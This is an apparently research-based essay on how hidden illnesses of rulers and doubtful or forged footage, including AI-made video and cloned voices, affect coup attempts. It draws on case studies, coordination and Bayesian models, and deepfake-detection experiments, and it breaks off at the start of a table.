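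The constitution passed the presidency to the prime minister if the president died, resigned or became incapacitated. It had no rules for deciding when a president was incapacitated, so Ben Ali appointed the doctors himself. Meisler counts seven of them. They gave no diagnosis and wrote only that Bourguiba's health no longer allowed him to carry out his functions. CIA's *Tunisia* (1987), an intelligence memorandum written nine days later, lists six doctors and says that some were Bourguiba's own physicians. In his declaration, reproduced in *Tunisia* (Ben Ali, 1987), the new president cited the medical report and article 57 of the constitution, and took command of the armed forces in the same sentence.

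Bourguiba probably was incapacitated. He had recently named two ambassadors to the United Nations in quick succession, and a Western resident of Tunis told Meisler that he had looked close to idiocy on television. But his health had been failing for some time, so it doesn't explain why Ben Ali acted that week. The CIA analysts linked the timing to Bourguiba's demand for new trials and death sentences for Islamist prisoners, which they thought would have set off more violence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Relief greets unexpectedly smooth changing of the guard in Tunisia* suggests a more personal motive, that Ben Ali apparently feared Bourguiba would replace him while he was away at a summit in Amman.

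The French-language study *Tunisie : quelle transition démocratique ?* calls the event a "medical coup d'état", and the troops around the palace justify calling it a coup. The certificate gave officials and foreign governments a lawful reason to accept a takeover that the troops had already made hard to reverse. According to the CIA memorandum, foreign reactions were uniformly positive. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 also said that their president was too ill to govern, but he was healthy and their claim convinced few people.

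To rebut the medical certificate, Bourguiba would have had to show that he could still govern, not just that he was alive. But by then Ben Ali controlled both the building he was in and the television station.

### Two days in Malawi

President Bingu wa Mutharika of Malawi collapsed at a meeting in his official residence at about 11:10 a.m. on 5 April 2012. The Commission of Inquiry (2013) found that he died in the ambulance, which reached the hospital in Lilongwe fifteen minutes after he collapsed. By 2:30 p.m., ten people besides the medical staff knew he was dead. They included his wife, his daughter, his brother Peter, who was foreign minister, and the heads of the army, the police and the intelligence service.

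The vice president, Joyce Banda, was the lawful successor, but the ruling party had expelled her in 2010 and the government had since shut her out of cabinet meetings. Nobody had to swear her in while Mutharika was officially alive.

The Commission describes the concealment in detail. The president's doctor, on the instructions of the government's chief secretary, told an air ambulance crew from South Africa that their patient was being stabilised. He left the medical equipment connected to the body and did not record the death in the hospital file. At eight that evening, state television announced that the president was ill and would fly to South Africa for treatment. The flight papers listed him as Daniel Phiri but gave his real passport number. His body went without preservation for about eighteen hours and had begun to decompose when it reached a South African mortuary.

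Ministers used the time to try to stop Banda. On the morning of 6 April the cabinet heard that the president was sick abroad, though some members had known since the previous afternoon that he was dead. The cabinet agreed to ask the High Court to block Banda's swearing-in. After filing the papers, ministers planned to treat the vice presidency as vacant too and elect Peter Mutharika acting president under a clause for simultaneous vacancies. Near midnight six ministers went on television to prepare the public.

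Few people can have believed the official story by then. Reporters from a private radio station had broadcast live from the hospital on the first afternoon. Private media reported that the president's relatives had left and that his ambulance was waiting at the exit that staff used to take bodies to the mortuary. People could learn more of the truth from these details than from any official statement, and faking all of them would have been hard.

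The army commander, General Henry Odillo, already knew the truth, and the ministers needed his help. The Commission found that a senior minister asked him on the first evening whether the army would take over if the plan led to violence. He refused. The next day Banda telephoned to invite him to her press conference, and he sent two generals to her residence to salute her. The Commission judged that this changed the course of events. On 7 April the attorney general dropped the court case and a private lawyer refused to take it on. South Africa, which had the body, had reportedly warned that its president would announce the death if Malawi delayed. Malawi's government announced the death that day, and Banda took the oath that afternoon.

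Banda appointed the Commission and its findings clearly favour her, which is a reason for caution. The chief secretary and the two ministers most involved denied both that they had learned of the death at the hospital and that anyone had asked the army to step in. The Commission based its account of the army's role on Odillo's testimony, which the police chief supported when he was recalled. The forged flight papers and the eight o'clock statement are enough to establish the concealment without relying on anyone's memory of a private conversation.

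The men involved faced few lasting consequences. The Nation's *Govt drops cases linked to Bingu* reports that the government dropped the treason case against the six ministers after Peter Mutharika became president. Mutharika held office from 2014 to 2020 and, according to Chatham House's *Malawi’s election result provides lessons for Africa* (2025), won it back at 85.

### The captive king

In *When Illness Strikes the Leader*, Post and Robins (1993) call the ailing ruler a "captive king". The ruler needs his inner circle to hide his illness, and they need him in office because their own positions depend on his. The weaker he becomes, the more power they hold in his name and the more they stand to lose by admitting he is ill. They may refuse to let him resign, or they may want him to go but be unable to say so safely.

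The standard example is Woodrow Wilson, the American president. A stroke in October 1919 paralysed his left side. His wife, Edith, decided which papers and visitors reached him, while his doctor, Cary Grayson, gave the press vague bulletins about nervous exhaustion. When the secretary of state raised the possibility of handing power to the vice president, Grayson and Wilson's private secretary refused to certify that the president was disabled. In December two senators, one of them a hostile Republican, visited to check his condition. They found Wilson in bed with his paralysed arm under the covers, talking clearly and making a joke, and they told reporters that his mind was sound. He stayed in office until March 1921.

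The American constitution at the time, like the Tunisian one in 1987, provided for a president's inability to govern but didn't say who should decide. This gave a great deal of power to whoever controlled the medical evidence. It protected the American president, whose doctor was loyal to him, but allowed the Tunisian prime minister, who chose the doctors, to remove the president.

Wilson's government survived, but the concealment may still have done harm. In an interview with Estrada, the political scientist Rose McDermott blamed the Senate's failure to pass the League of Nations treaty on a sudden, unexplained change of mind by Wilson. His opponents in the Senate were also responsible for much of that failure.

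Nigeria's President Umaru Yar'Adua left for a Saudi hospital in November 2009 without formally handing power to his vice president, Goodluck Jonathan. As in Wilson's case, much of the suspicion fell on his wife and a few aides. In January 2010, after weeks of rumours that he was dead or brain-damaged, the BBC broadcast a telephone interview in which a weak voice said that he was recovering and hoped to return to work. The interview helped to settle whether he was alive. The constitution let the vice president act for the president once the president had told parliament in writing that he was away or unable to serve. Yar'Adua had sent no such letter, but in February the Senate accepted the broadcast in place of one, and Jonathan became acting president. Yar'Adua came home two weeks later, at night and in an ambulance, never appeared in public again, and died in May.

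Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, was last seen in public on 27 February 2021. On 12 March the prime minister said that he had spoken to Magufuli and that the president was well and working hard. Police arrested people for spreading rumours that Magufuli was sick. On 17 March the vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, announced on television that he had died of a heart condition, and two days later she took the oath as president. Opposition politicians suspected that he had died of COVID-19, or earlier than the government said. Even if they were right, the concealment did not stop Hassan, his lawful successor, from taking office.

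### Old pictures, wrong pictures

North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, disappeared from view in mid-August 2008 after what foreign officials believed was a stroke. In October, state media released photographs of him inspecting a military unit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Photos of Kim meet with skepticism* (2008) reported that the setting closely resembled the one in pictures from August, and that experts suspected the photographs were old.

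The Times of London and the BBC raised more technical objections to a picture released on 5 November, in which Kim posed with rows of soldiers, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *(UPDATED) Images of Kim Jong il likely faked* (2008). They said that the shadow of Kim's legs fell at a different angle from the soldiers' shadows, that a black line behind the front row stopped on either side of him, and that some pixels beside his legs did not seem to match. The Korea specialist Aidan Foster-Carter said that only producing Kim in person would end the speculation.

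*Scientific American* then asked Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, to examine the picture. Citing his examination, Museum of Hoaxes' *Kim Jong-Il's Shadow* concludes that, despite the oddities, the photograph does not appear to have been doctored. But Bronx Documentary Center's *North Korea*, part of an exhibition on altered images, still presents it as a probable fake. Farid's examination also did not establish when the picture was taken.

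Doubts about Kim Jong-il persisted even after former president Bill Clinton met him in 2009. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did President Clinton meet N. Korea's Kim Jong-il or his look-alike?* quoted a South Korean researcher who thought it possible that actors were standing in for Kim at some of his many public appearances. This suspicion was far-fetched, but it was reasonable to distrust the state's pictures. Poynter's *North Korea distributes manipulated funeral photo of Kim Jong-il* describes how someone removed a group of men from an official photograph of his funeral procession in 2011. The Associated Press noticed because it had a picture from an independent camera, taken moments earlier, that showed the men. Comparing the two pictures exposed the alteration more easily than studying the pixels could have.

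Newspapers can also publish a false picture without any government's help. On 24 January 2013 the Spanish daily El País ran a front-page photograph of a man with a tube in his mouth and identified him as President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, who had gone to Cuba for cancer surgery in December. The image came from a video of a different patient that had been online since 2008. The paper removed it from its website within about half an hour and tried to recall the printed copies. Venezuela's government called the publication grotesque, and could now point to a real error whenever foreign reporters said, correctly, that Chávez was gravely ill. In February officials released photographs of him in bed between his daughters, holding a recent copy of the Cuban newspaper Granma. He died on 5 March.

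In July 2019, rumours spread that President Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow of Turkmenistan was dead, after he had not been seen for some weeks. On 4 August state television broadcast a montage of him riding a bicycle, bowling, shooting, and driving a car in circles near a burning gas crater. The clips were undated, like the Iranian one of Mojtaba Khamenei. About a week later he received Russia's prime minister at a conference on the Caspian coast. That meeting settled the question, because the prime minister was a foreign visitor with no reason to lie for him.

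None of these pictures is known to have led anyone to try to take power. Leadership crises involved faked, recycled and mislabelled images, and genuine images that people refused to believe, before AI could generate images. With the older methods, North Korean editors could reuse a photograph of Kim standing still, but could not easily fake footage of him answering a question about that day's news.

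### Why some regimes held

The quality of the proof does not distinguish the stable cases from the unstable ones. North Korea and Turkmenistan released some of the least convincing evidence and their rulers stayed in power, while Guinea's officials announced a death plainly and lost power within two days. Rulers with a firm hold on the army can risk releasing a silly montage, and that hold may be what kept them safe, so their survival does not show that bad evidence is harmless. The length of the concealment does not explain much either, since Wilson's lasted well over a year and Malawi's lasted two days.

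Organised armed rivals matter more. In Syria and Guinea, the challengers had troops, weapons and ambitions before the ruler's final crisis. In Tunisia, Ben Ali, a general, had kept the interior ministry when he became prime minister. The challengers in all three countries could act quickly because they had little left to arrange. In Tanzania and the United States, the ruler's inner circle faced no such rival, and doubts about his health led to arguments, rumours and arrests.

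An accepted successor also helps. Tanzania and Malawi each had a vice president whom the constitution named as the next ruler, and Chávez had publicly chosen Nicolás Maduro before his last operation. Syria had had no vice president since 1974. Khaddam recalls that in 1982 Assad asked party leaders to write down their nominee for the post, apparently expecting most to choose Rifaat, and never mentioned the matter again after the count. When Assad fell ill the following year, nobody had confirmed or rejected his brother's claim. The Hoover Institution essay argues that ruling families settle the succession early so that supporters can expect their privileges to outlast the ruler. But North Korea had no publicly named heir in 2008 and there is no sign of a coup attempt, so a known successor can't be essential.

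Guinea and Malawi are the closest comparison. Each had a lawful successor whom powerful people wanted to keep out, and in each the head of the army backed the constitution. Guinea's army chief stood beside Somparé on television, which was at least as public as the salute Malawi's generals gave Banda. But a general's support helps only to the extent that he controls his own officers. Malawi's soldiers followed their commander, whereas Guinea's junior officers had mutinied seven months earlier, controlled most of the weapons, and sent 22 generals into retirement within a week.

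### The crises nobody remembers

These ten cases can suggest explanations, but they can't provide a rate. Soldiers moved in three of them, far more than the 6% that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found for deaths in office. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason for caution, because writers choose Syria and Guinea for what happened there, and uneventful handovers rarely get a book or an official inquiry.

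The Hoover essay mentions four African presidents and prime ministers who died in office in 2012, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau and Malawi, after keeping their health secret. Ghana's vice president took the oath on the day of the death, and Ethiopia's deputy prime minister took over about as quietly. Guinea-Bissau had a coup, but it came three months after the death, in the middle of an election. The Malawian inquiry alone would therefore give a poor idea of what usually happens. The essay also says that all four leaders had sought treatment abroad. If that refers to Mutharika's last flight, it repeats the cover story that he was travelling for treatment.

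Many democratic leaders also hid illnesses from their voters. WBEZ's *What Happens When Political Leaders Get Sick?* lists Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill, John F. Kennedy and François Mitterrand among them, and none of these four lost office to a coup.

The record is probably even less complete for illnesses that passed without a crisis. If a ruler has a small stroke, spends a month out of sight and recovers, and his doctor never talks, historians have nothing to count. Some failed plots are missing too, because a frightened court may deal with the plotters in private. But plots are less likely to disappear completely, since they usually leave behind dismissed officers, exiles or widows who can describe them.

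## How does doubtful footage change what plotters and loyalists do?

Officers who did not plan a coup can still decide whether it succeeds, and they may have only hours to choose a side. Doubtful footage affects coups mainly through these officers, because they use broadcasts to guess which side will win.

### Picking the winning side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Older accounts treated a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins, or as an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. But most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to Orbach's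 review *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They were looking after themselves and their soldiers, so they chose the side that seemed more likely to win.

Singh models this with a standard game called the battle of the sexes, as Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. The two players want different outcomes, but both would rather agree than clash.

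In an invented example, two colonels each command a regiment in the capital. One prefers the plotters and the other prefers the president. Each colonel gets 3 points if both regiments end up on his preferred side, 2 if both end up on the other side, and nothing if they fight each other. Let p be the probability a colonel assigns to the other joining the coup. The colonel who prefers the plotters joins if 3p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p above 0.4. The colonel who prefers the president joins if 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), which means p above 0.6. If a broadcast persuades each colonel that there is, say, a 70% chance the other has joined, both join and the president falls, even though one of them wanted to keep him.

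Singh calls producing this belief "making a fact". *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book, describes it as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined the rebels. Plotters who capture a television station should therefore use their airtime to announce that they have won, rather than to air their grievances. If enough officers believe them, the announcement may come true. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the most important thing for a coup is to appear inevitable.

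The theory has weak points. Sutton notes that only two patterns support it statistically: coups by senior officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. Generals may succeed more often because they are more believable on television, but they also command more troops. The Strategy Bridge points out that Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters confused the senior command with their messages until loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Broadcasts probably matter most when officers have no strong loyalty to either side and nobody nearby is ready to use force.

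### Why well-informed officers follow public news

*Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith, 2018) gives a reason to think that a doubtful video can influence even a colonel with a friend in the president's household.

Their model has two large groups. Opponents choose whether to rebel, and supporters of the regime choose whether to defend it or desert. The regime survives if

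w + λE > R,

where R is the share of opponents who rebel, E is the share of supporters who defend the regime, λ is the weight of the supporters relative to the opponents, and w is the strength the regime has without anyone's help. Everyone wants to be on the winning side, in the sense that rebelling is worthwhile only if the regime falls and defending it is worthwhile only if it survives.

Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is. Each person sees one public signal, which everybody else sees too, and one private signal. Both signals equal the truth plus a random error. If the public signal has precision a and the private one has precision b, a person's best estimate is

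(a × public signal + b × private signal) / (a + b).

If a = 1, an outsider whose private information is no better than the news (b = 1) gives the news half the weight in his estimate, while an insider with excellent private information (b = 9) gives it a tenth.

In the model, insiders respond to public news exactly as less informed people do, even though they know more about the regime. Each person deserts or rebels when his estimate of the regime's strength falls below some cutoff, and public news shifts both groups' cutoffs by the same amount. Insiders can judge the regime's strength without the news, but they need it to predict what less informed people, who rely on it heavily, will do. Tyson and Smith conclude that a regime can't keep its supporters loyal just by assuring them that it is strong, and that it must also give its opponents similar information.

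This suggests that a fake video of a dead president could make a colonel desert even if he had spoken to the president an hour earlier. He would only have to think that the other colonels believed it, or that they expected their own men to believe it. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, found a similar effect in a model of street protests, where elites "overreact" to a protest because it is public.

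The model behind this result assumes that errors in the public signal are random and that everyone knows roughly how large they are, but a palace chooses which videos to release and may have faked them. The model also assumes that people reason correctly through long chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, note that laboratory experiments have given this family of models only limited support, and that theories in which people think just a few steps ahead often fit behaviour better. The model is a reasonable guide to why public news has a large influence, but not to the size of that influence.

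### What a video does to one officer's belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the effect of forgery on a single officer's belief. All the numbers here are invented.

An officer thinks there is a 40% chance that the ruler is incapacitated. He also thinks that a fit ruler would release a convincing video 90% of the time. In a world where forgery is difficult, the circle around an incapacitated ruler could produce such a video only 5% of the time. If the officer sees one, his belief that the ruler is incapacitated becomes

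(0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.04.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary rulers. Sixty are fit, and 54 of them release a video. Forty are incapacitated, and the people around them manage to fake a video for two of them. So two of the 56 videos, or about 4%, come from the palace of an incapacitated ruler.

If forgery becomes easy enough that an incapacitated ruler's circle succeeds in faking a video 60% of the time, 24 of the 78 videos are fake. Seeing a video then lowers the officer's belief that the ruler is incapacitated only to about 31%.

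Easy forgery also makes silence weaker evidence that a ruler is incapacitated. When forgery is difficult, 44 of the 100 rulers release nothing, and 38 of those (86%) are incapacitated. When it is easy, only 22 release nothing, and 16 of those (73%) are incapacitated.

| | After a convincing video | After no video |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery succeeds 5% of the time | 4% | 86% |
| Forgery succeeds 60% of the time | 31% | 73% |

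When video can be convincingly faked, footage of a leader is less reassuring, and the absence of footage is weaker evidence of trouble. An officer who sees no video can reason that palace officials with something to hide would probably have faked one by now.

The officer's average belief is the same in both worlds. Over many repetitions, his low beliefs after videos and high beliefs after silence would average out to 40%, where he started. When forgery gets cheaper, an officer who knows how common it is learns less from what he sees, but he doesn't become more suspicious overall.

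However, officers may misjudge how common forgery is. Suppose the palace can fake a video 60% of the time but an officer thinks the figure is 5%. After seeing a fake, he will be 96% sure that the ruler is well. If the true figure is 5% and he thinks it is 60%, then after seeing a genuine video of a healthy ruler he will still think there is a 31% chance that the ruler is incapacitated. A ruler can therefore suffer from a reputation for forgery even if his staff can rarely fake a video. How well people can spot fakes is a separate question.

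The calculation also assumes that healthy rulers nearly always respond to doubts, but some don't. If a fit ruler released a video only 30% of the time, silence in the first world would raise the officer's belief from 40% to just 48%. For a ruler who often disappears, such as Paul Biya, a missing video means little in either world.

### Why the net effect has no fixed sign

Whether cheap forgery makes the officer more likely to join a coup depends on how sure he has to be before he acts. In Baker and colleagues' model, someone who joins a coup gains b if it succeeds and loses k if it fails. Joining is worthwhile when the probability of success is above

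k / (b + k).

An officer who would gain three times as much from success as he would lose from failure acts once the chance of success reaches 25%. If the gain and the loss are equal, he acts at 50%, and if he would lose four times as much as he could gain, he waits for 80%. To connect this with the earlier example, we assume that the coup will succeed if the ruler is incapacitated and fail if he is fit.

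| Belief at which the officer joins | Chance that he joins, forgery difficult | Chance that he joins, forgery easy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 100% |
| 50% | 44% | 22% |
| 80% | 44% | 0% |

Easy forgery makes the boldest of the three officers more likely to join a coup and the most cautious less likely. When forgery is difficult, all three stay loyal if they see a video and join if they don't. When forgery is easy, the boldest officer joins whether or not he sees a video, because even a good one leaves his suspicion at 31%, above his limit of 25%. The most cautious officer never joins, because his suspicion rises only to 73% without a video, which is below his limit.

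The middle row shows that the fall in risk benefits only the circle governing in an incapacitated ruler's name. They face a coup 95% of the time when forgery is difficult and 40% of the time when it is easy. A fit ruler faces the same risk in both cases, because the officer acts against him only when he fails to release a video, which happens 10% of the time.

Failed plotters often face prison or execution, so most officers are probably on the cautious side. Easy forgery may therefore protect more rulers than it endangers. But a few bold officers can start a coup, and the cautious majority may then follow them because they expect to lose otherwise. The example can't show which effect is larger in any real country.

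### What each side can do with a forgery

Plotters once had to capture a television station before they could present their takeover as a fact. Now they can post a fake video of the president resigning, or of his body, from anywhere. A president who is well can respond, so a fake video of his death helps plotters most when he is slow to do so because he is on a plane, under anaesthetic or already in their custody. Forgery can also hurt plotters, because if they have killed the president, loyal officers may dismiss genuine pictures of his body as fake and keep fighting.

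The palace can fake a video to reassure its supporters, but officers who discover the fake will probably take it as near-proof that the ruler is incapacitated, since a healthy ruler has little reason to use one. The people around a ruler in a coma may still think the risk is worth taking, because officers will also read silence as bad news.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, analyse a contest in which both sides manipulate what people see. A citizen's private signal is

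x = θ + y − z + random error,

where θ is the regime's true strength, y is its propaganda and z is the opposition's. Citizens take the signal at face value and attack the regime if it looks weak enough. Both sides know the regime's true strength, but neither knows how many committed opponents will attack whatever they see.

In the model, neither side produces propaganda when the regime is extremely strong or extremely weak, because the outcome is already clear. Near the point of collapse, the regime stops its propaganda and the opposition increases its own. The regime stops partly because the model assumes that it gains almost nothing if it only just survives. A real ruler who expected to be executed if he lost power would value even a narrow escape, and his staff would probably keep making videos until the end. The model's result therefore may not mean that fakes during a real crisis will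 come mostly from plotters.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova accept that their assumption that people are naive may overstate the power of propaganda. They contrast their work with Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011), where citizens know that the regime has reasons to mislead them. These citizens may still be influenced, because they can't completely separate the propaganda from the truth.

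If neither side can produce footage that the other side's soldiers trust, people who can enter the sickroom become more valuable. A garrison commander who no longer believes the evening news will want to hear from the president's doctor or head of security. Either can tell him the truth, lie to him, or make him wait while they negotiate with his rivals.

Most dictators already had more to fear from insiders than from outsiders. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, cites data compiled by Milan Svolik on dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Some of these insiders could check on the ruler in person, which limits how much footage can matter.

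### Attempts, successes and quiet capture

A coup attempt, a successful coup and a quiet takeover by the inner circle need different conditions, so doubtful footage may make one more likely and another less likely.

Coup attempts become likelier when an organised group already wants power and sees doubt about the ruler's health as a chance to recruit, or when officers fear that a rival will move first. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, describes how surviving one attempt can protect a regime from others. Every officer then knows that the regime is fairly strong, and each may stay loyal because he expects the others to, however unhappy they all become. Such doubt could weaken this effect if officers think the regime's strength depended on the ruler personally, but his absence may not change much if they think it came from the party or the army.

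More coup attempts need not mean a higher success rate. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and it stays near one half even when attempts become rarer. Baker and colleagues find that at least one coup succeeded in 376 (45%) of the 839 country-years with coup activity between 1950 and 2021, and that this rate was fairly stable over time. If Capozza is right and forgery made recruiting easier, there could be more successful coups and more failed ones, with little change in the share that succeed.

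A coup is more likely to succeed when a claim reaches many officers at once and the ruler can't answer it for several hours. Capozza argues that undecided officers hurry to join because the winners purge those who chose the wrong side. A single convincing fake in the first hour could start such a rush. In Baker and colleagues' data, 71 of the 82 coups with broad support succeeded, while all 198 labelled conspiratorial failed. This fits the idea that the number of supporters matters, but the contrast comes partly from how the coups were labelled, because a plot that the police break up early will look like a conspiracy and a coup that is already winning soon attracts supporters.

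If officers no longer believe any footage, plotters too lose the ability to use it to convince them that a coup has succeeded. Units will then tend to stay in barracks, which gives the advantage to whoever has troops closest to the palace.

*Quiet capture*, in which the inner circle keeps an incapacitated ruler in office and governs in his name, is more likely when few people have access to him and they agree with one another. It is also more likely when officials are used to governing without him and supporters expect their rewards to continue. Forged footage only has to be good enough to keep cautious officers from acting.

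A ruling circle that uses fake footage to hide its leader's incapacity is much less able to control its own members than to deter outsiders. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) argues that all dictators, strong or weak, try to look invulnerable, and that convincing evidence of strength deters challengers from outside the regime more than it deters reshuffles within it. A simulated ruler could frighten off rebels and protesters, but not the colleagues who know that he is unconscious. Any of those colleagues could also expose the deception by letting a general see him.

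### Does doubt lead to action?

The German officers' plot of 20 July 1944 is a good test of how doubt affects plotters and loyalists, because for several hours many officers did not know whether Hitler was alive. A bomb had exploded at his headquarters, and the conspirators in Berlin were telling commanders that the whole army had joined them. Orbach writes that this influenced many officers at first. But the conspirators failed to capture the radio stations, and in the late afternoon Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced by radio that Hitler was alive. Even some supporters of the plot then began to desert it.

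Major Otto Remer's battalion was sealing off the government quarter on the plotters' orders when Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler. Remer recognised the voice and turned his troops against the plot. An officer who received that call today would have to consider whether someone had cloned the voice.

Doubt about whether Hitler was alive helped the plotters recruit in 1944, but they had planned the coup long before. Proof that he was alive was unusually powerful because both sides believed German soldiers would not follow the generals while he lived. Few rulers have that kind of following, and a general who wants to replace an unpopular president may not care whether the president is alive.

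In February 1936, junior officers in Tokyo killed several leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Nobody doubted that the emperor was alive, but officers were unsure which side he was on, and some undecided ones seemed ready to join the revolt. The emperor then ordered the army to put it down, and the rebels lost their support. A fake message from him might have done great damage in the first hours, though his courtiers and generals could have checked with him in person.

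During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered the plotters' television broadcast by speaking to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Orbach argues that with so many channels available, plotters can no longer convince people with one broadcast that a coup has succeeded. The call alone doesn't explain the coup's failure, since crowds surrounded the tanks and every major opposition party denounced the plotters.

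False information has also helped to defeat a coup. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin's side spread exaggerated reports that large numbers of soldiers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters had far more force, but they became almost certain that their troops would disobey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

In all four cases the plotters had moved before the crucial broadcast, order or rumour. The cases are evidence that information affects who joins a coup and who deserts it, but they don't show much about whether doubt makes anyone start one. Data from Baker and colleagues weakly suggest that doubt may often discourage coups. Their index of how reliable a country's information is averages 0.12 in years without a coup, 0.21 in years with a failed coup and 0.27 in years with a successful one. The countries vary so widely that these raw differences prove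 little, but they fit the idea that officers find it easier to act together when they can trust what they hear.

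## Can people tell real footage from fake, and does calling real footage fake work?

Most people are only slightly better than chance at telling real footage from AI-made fakes, and they often mistake real clips for fakes. In experiments, politicians have gained support by calling real evidence fake, but this works much more reliably against written reports than against video. Nearly all of this research tested ordinary viewers rather than soldiers deciding whether to obey a ruler they can't see in person.

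### What viewers get right

Viewers can mistake a fake for real footage or real footage for a fake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The hit rate is the share of fakes that viewers call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that they call fake. The false-alarm rate matters most to a healthy ruler who releases genuine proof of life, because it shows how much of the audience will reject a real video.

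The newest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), combined 51 experiments with 13,197 participants and covers only still pictures of faces. Average accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and participants did better on real faces than on fakes. Accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 56 papers, first appeared under the title *As good as chance*.

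Viewers do only a little better with video from current generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real, and the rest came from the commercial generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 62% of the AI clips and called 37% of the real ones AI-generated.

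Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found almost the same false-alarm rate, 36%, among 87 viewers who could replay each clip as often as they liked. The hit rate depended heavily on how the fakes were made. Viewers caught 79% of clips animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 produced from a written description, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random. They also called real footage of natural scenery fake slightly more than half the time.

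Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) did better, catching 72% of the deepfakes and calling 21% of the real videos fake. That false-alarm rate is within the range of the eight older video studies reviewed in *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), in which people called between 12% and 25% of real clips fake. The higher false-alarm rates that Xue, Sarfraz and their colleagues found could mean that viewers have become more suspicious, or just that silent clips give them little evidence to judge by.

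Confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of the clips right and were on average 62% sure of their answers, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% sure. So a commander who asks two colleagues about a video will learn little from how certain each sounds.

Cloned voices are also hard to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, the clones were made with cheap tools that need only a small amount of recorded speech, and listeners still tended to judge them human. A telephone call like the one that convinced Major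 Remer in 1944 that Hitler was alive would therefore be much weaker evidence today.

### Software that looks for fakes

Automatic detectors learn from examples of real and fake material. They can be extremely good at spotting fakes like those they trained on, but very bad at spotting others.

*Warning*, a 2023 study, measured how well detectors and human listeners tell fake speech from real. It used a score called AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real recording, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. The detectors scored 100% on familiar kinds of material but 25% on unfamiliar material, far worse than guessing, because they often mistook real speech for fake. Human listeners scored about 74%.

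People have also judged video more accurately than software in several recent tests. In *FakeParts* (2025), where many of the fakes altered only part of a real clip, 80 people averaged 75% accuracy, higher than every automatic method tested. People also did better than software in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026). They were right 99% of the time when they called a clip fake, but they missed 29% of the fakes.

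Other comparisons favour the software. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found some results favouring people and others favouring software, and warned that the studies are hard to compare because they measure performance differently.

Poor picture quality seems to hurt software detectors more than people. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found that people's lead over detectors was greatest on low- and medium-quality clips. Compression removes fine detail, which may include the traces detectors rely on, but a person can still judge whether a gesture looks natural. People and software also made different mistakes, so combining their judgments worked better than using either alone.

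This is a serious weakness in a coup, because a battalion commander is unlikely to receive the original file. He may instead get a copy filmed off a television and forwarded several times through a messaging app.

### What a "90% accurate" verdict means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. A news agency uses it on 1,000 clips of politicians, 20 of which are fake. The detector flags 18 of the fakes and 98 of the 980 real clips, so only about 16% of the 116 clips it flags are fake.

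Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give the general formula. If π is the share of clips that are fake, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged clip is fake is

Hπ / (Hπ + F(1 − π)).

When fakes are rare (π is small), false alarms outnumber hits. But fakes may be much more common among videos of a ruler whom nobody has seen for weeks than among videos in general. In the earlier example of an officer judging whether a ruler was incapacitated, 24 of the 78 reassuring videos (31%) were fake once forgery became easy. The table shows what the same detector, or viewers as accurate as Xue and colleagues' participants, would add in that example.

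| Share of fakes | Who judges the clip | Chance it is fake if judged fake | Chance it is fake if judged real |
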